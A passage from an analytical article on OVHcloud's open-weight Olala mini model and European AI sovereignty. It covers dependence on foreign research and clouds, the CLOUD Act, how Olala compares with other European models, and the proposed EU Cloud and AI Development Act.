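Olala is in a much stronger position on computing sites. Public bodies own or control the three supercomputers, which are all in the EU, and OVHcloud has its own data centres for running the model. But Europe as a whole has too few data centres. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the European Commission regards this shortage as one of two critical weaknesses, the other being dependence on a few foreign cloud companies.

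### Research, data and people

Much of Olala mini's design comes from abroad. Researchers at American universities and companies developed Mamba-3, and a team from Microsoft and Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed differential attention. The tokenizer very probably comes from Alibaba. Klaba is open about such borrowing. He told Marchandon that the industry was entering a "second wave", in which newcomers build on the work of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

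Such borrowing is fairly safe, because nobody can take back a published paper or a file that the team has already copied. But foreign labs could stop publishing. European teams would then have to find improvements themselves, which would take more researchers and more computing time for experiments that fail.

Other European projects borrow too. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* thanks Nvidia, Hugging Face and Ai2, and says that the model's chat format comes from a Qwen model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European companies and research institutions, lists versions of Ai2's OLMo 3 on its Hugging Face page.

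If Olala mini's training text came from the usual collections of web pages, much of it passed through Common Crawl, an American non-profit. Here too, a copy stored in Europe would remain usable if Common Crawl closed.

The team is in Paris, according to OVHcloud's announcement of the Dragon LLM purchase. The team had about 15 employees a year before the launch, so a foreign lab that hired five people would take about a third of it. Users could still run Olala mini, but they might wait much longer for its successor.

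### Weights and distribution

Olala mini reduces dependence most by letting users keep their own copy of its weights. A bank that stores the 14 GB file on its own computers needs no further permission from OVHcloud or anyone else to use the model. No government could switch it off remotely, as the US government in effect did with Anthropic's models.

The same is true of a Chinese or American model with open weights. A bank could run Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers under the same kind of licence, and its data would be just as private. Olala mini's European origin adds three smaller benefits:

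- A European team knows how to make the next version, whereas Alibaba or Meta could decide to keep future models to itself.
- The developer is easier to hold to EU law, including the rules on copyright and training data.
- Customers can pay the people who built the model to adapt it, without sending their data outside Europe.

These matter more to a company planning ten years ahead than to one that only wants to sort its mail next month.

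OVHcloud distributes the model's files through Hugging Face, an American company that could remove them if a US law or sanction required it. People who hadn't yet downloaded the model would then have to find it elsewhere. This is the easiest dependence to end, because OVHcloud could offer the files from one of its half a million servers, and the Apache licence lets anyone else offer them too.

### The cloud and the reach of foreign law

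Customers who use Olala mini on OVHcloud's servers depend on OVHcloud and on the governments that can give it orders. Those governments can stop a service, as the Anthropic case shows, or demand the data a company holds.

The best-known law of the second kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets US authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored in another country. A European hospital that uses Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud therefore cannot rule out such a demand by choosing a data centre in Frankfurt. The hospital can encrypt stored files with a key that only it holds, but a language model normally has to process readable text.

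OVHcloud is a French company, which makes such a demand much harder, though it also does business in the United States. In *OVHcloud bets on control as cloud customers eye costs, sovereignty*, Goovaerts (2026) described its data centre in Virginia and wrote that a separate US structure is meant to protect European customers' data. The idea is that the American business cannot hand over data it doesn't control. How well this works depends on who can actually reach the data, including through shared staff and software.

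Other countries can demand data as well. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud to give Canadian police data about customers whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia, and the company contested the order. French authorities can also demand data from OVHcloud, which may matter to a customer in another EU country. Customers who run the model on their own computers do not have to send their data to a cloud company, and Olala mini is small enough to make that practical.

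European cloud companies hold a small share of their home market. The European Commission puts that share at about 29% in 2017, according to Inside Global Tech, and the market researcher Synergy put it at about 15% in 2025. One small model is unlikely to change that. OVHcloud already ran other developers' models for customers before it had its own, so a company could choose a European cloud for AI without Olala.

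### Olala beside other European models

Europe already had open models trained on public supercomputers. The table shows one model or project from each of the best-known efforts. Mistral updates its range every few months, so its row shows an example rather than its newest model.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Training machine | What the developer published | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
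| Olala mini | France | 6.8 billion (1 billion active) | Jupiter, MeluXina, Jean Zay | Weights | November 2026 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 675 billion (41 billion active) | 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs | Weights | December 2025 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | Alps | Weights, code, checkpoints and the means to rebuild the data | September 2025 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Portugal and partners | 22 billion | MareNostrum 5 | Weights, code and web data | 2025 |
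| TildeOpen | Latvia | 30 billion | LUMI | Weights | September 2025 |
| Luciole-8B | France | 8 billion | Jean Zay | Weights and training recipes | By 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU consortium | 2 and 9 billion (test models) | Time on LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 | Weights of test models | In development in spring 2026 |

Every machine named in the table is public, so Mistral is the exception. Even Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo for computing time when it released its first model in 2023. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) describes an earlier public effort in France, a model that the community behind Luciole trained on Jean Zay, aiming to correct the bias of today's major models towards English-speaking culture.

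Olala mini is also one of the smaller projects. Apertus 70B has 70 times as many active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If Olala mini was trained on ten trillion tokens, training Apertus 70B took roughly 100 times as many operations as training Olala mini. Training TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters, on about two trillion tokens took six times as many as Olala mini.

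The consortium has far more public computing time. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, more than three times what €7 million would buy at €2.50 an hour. The following spring, OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that the consortium was still training models with two billion parameters, some of them on four trillion tokens, to find the best mix of languages before training larger ones.

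Olala mini therefore adds little to the evidence that Europeans can train a model from scratch, which Mistral had already shown by 2023. Its contribution is more practical, because it is faster on a cheap computer than the conventional models in the table, and a profitable cloud company owns it, sells support for it and builds it into products. Many research models lack this commercial backing. Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1, for example, had 388 downloads in a month, and no company on Hugging Face was offering to run it.

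Some of the other models are probably better choices for certain languages. When choosing a model for Latvian or Breton, its training languages matter more than its country of origin. Tilde built TildeOpen for the languages of the Baltic countries and eastern Europe. About 30% of the training data for Luciole's base model is French, although its later instruction training was almost entirely in English, according to OpenLLM-France.

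### Objections

No critic quoted in the coverage cited here argues at length against Olala, so the objections below are inferences from the facts unless attributed to a named person.

Olala is too small to replace American or Chinese systems for difficult work, even by Klaba's own standard of more than 1,000 billion parameters. Debeugny replies that many companies have narrow tasks that don't need a frontier model. Suppose a firm sends 80% of its requests to Olala mini and the hardest 20% to an American model. If the American service stops, the firm still gets answers to 80% of its requests, which makes it safer than before. But it loses the other 20%, which may include the programming and research that earn the most money.

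A company can also prepare to switch models. OVHai LLM's software works with programs written for OpenAI's service, so moving a simple task to Olala mini or back requires few changes. A company that tests both models in advance can at least keep its basic services running during an outage.

**Public money helped a company listed on the stock exchange.** At least at first, the support went to a small independent firm, which OVHcloud later bought. The support was worth €7 million, about 0.6% of OVHcloud's annual revenue. The public got something in return, since anyone may use the weights, including OVHcloud's competitors.

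The purchase also kept the team under European ownership. In 2025, the American company TransPerfect bought Unbabel, another winner of the same EU competition. The Commission could better protect such investments by attaching conditions to any later sale.

The stronger part of this objection concerns what OVHcloud keeps. The most valuable result of the computing time is probably the knowledge of which experiments worked, and others can't read that from the weights. LINAGORA and Apertus's Swiss developers gave the public more by publishing their training recipes. A funder could reasonably ask a company to do the same, perhaps after a year.

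**The step in computation from Olala mini to version 2.0 is smaller than it looks.** With 100 to 300 billion parameters, 4% of them active, version 2.0 would need about four to 12 times as many operations as Olala mini for the same amount of text. This weakens the objection that a small model shows little about training one with over 100 billion parameters. Journal du Net came close to that objection when it regarded the November models mainly as a showcase for the team's skills.

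Engineering gets harder with a larger model. The memory needed to train one copy grows from 109 GB to 1,600 GB at 100 billion parameters, which takes at least 20 H100s instead of two. The team would have to divide the model in more ways, and each extra connection can slow down or fail. Choices that worked in a small model may also stop working in a larger one, as the SmolLM3 team found. Although Olala mini is good evidence that the team can run a training job on a supercomputer, it is weak evidence that its next model will be competitive.

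### What is still missing

Debeugny said a European AI industry needs talent, computing power, data and funding. He is satisfied with progress on computing power, but told Monde Numérique that the weak points are private funding and public purchasing, which should do more to support European companies.

Dragon LLM got free computing time from the EU competition, but it still had to pay its engineers. The competition gave it €250,000 in cash, while 15 engineers at an assumed €100,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year. Dragon LLM eventually sold itself to a larger company. Mistral instead raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led the round, and Nvidia also invested. Few European AI companies can raise that much.

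On public purchasing, the main EU measure of 2026 is the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed on 3 June. Its three aims are research, more data centres and greater autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act*. The third aim would introduce a common way for public bodies to judge how independent a cloud or AI service is. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises its four levels:

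| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with requirements for staff |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from non-EU countries |

An American company with data centres in the EU should be able to meet level 1 of these standards, though the higher levels would be much harder. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that the CLOUD Act makes it legally impossible for any American provider to meet the standards.

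Olala mini on OVHcloud's servers could plausibly reach level 3. Level 4 looks difficult for any service that uses Nvidia's chips, though much depends on how the final law defines control of the supply chain. On the same day, the Commission proposed a revised Chips Act, which would make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border semiconductor projects, Großwald reports. Even with that investment, new chip factories would take years to build.

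CADA would also give open-source products a preference in public purchasing, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). That preference could help Olala if open-weight models qualify as open source under the law. It might help Qwen just as much when a European cloud company runs the model, unless the preference also depends on where a model comes from.

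Some companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Warso and Irion (2026), by contrast, argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build an open European alternative. They object that it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information-security risk, and that its legal test, which refers to preserving public order, effectively excludes some public-sector activities. Even a very secure service can leave a government with only one supplier, the problem Debeugny described.

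EU politicians seem keen to rely less on foreign cloud providers, a push that Euronews covered on 11 November 2026 in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*. But the Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the Cloud and AI Development Act, and Jones Day gives late 2027 as the target for its adoption. The law can't bring OVHcloud any orders before then. It will also add to purchasing rules that are already a complex patchwork, as Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes, and small suppliers have the fewest lawyers to deal with those rules.

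Public bodies can already buy European services without the new law. In April, OVHcloud (2026) announced that the Commission had selected its consortium with DEEP, from Luxembourg's POST group, and the French company Clever Cloud to supply sovereign cloud services to EU institutions. The market is worth at most €180 million over six years. Even if OVHcloud received all of it, that would be €30 million a year, or 2.6% of its revenue. That income would take five to seven years to cover the €150 million to €200 million that Klaba expects a frontier project to cost, without counting the cost of supplying the cloud services.
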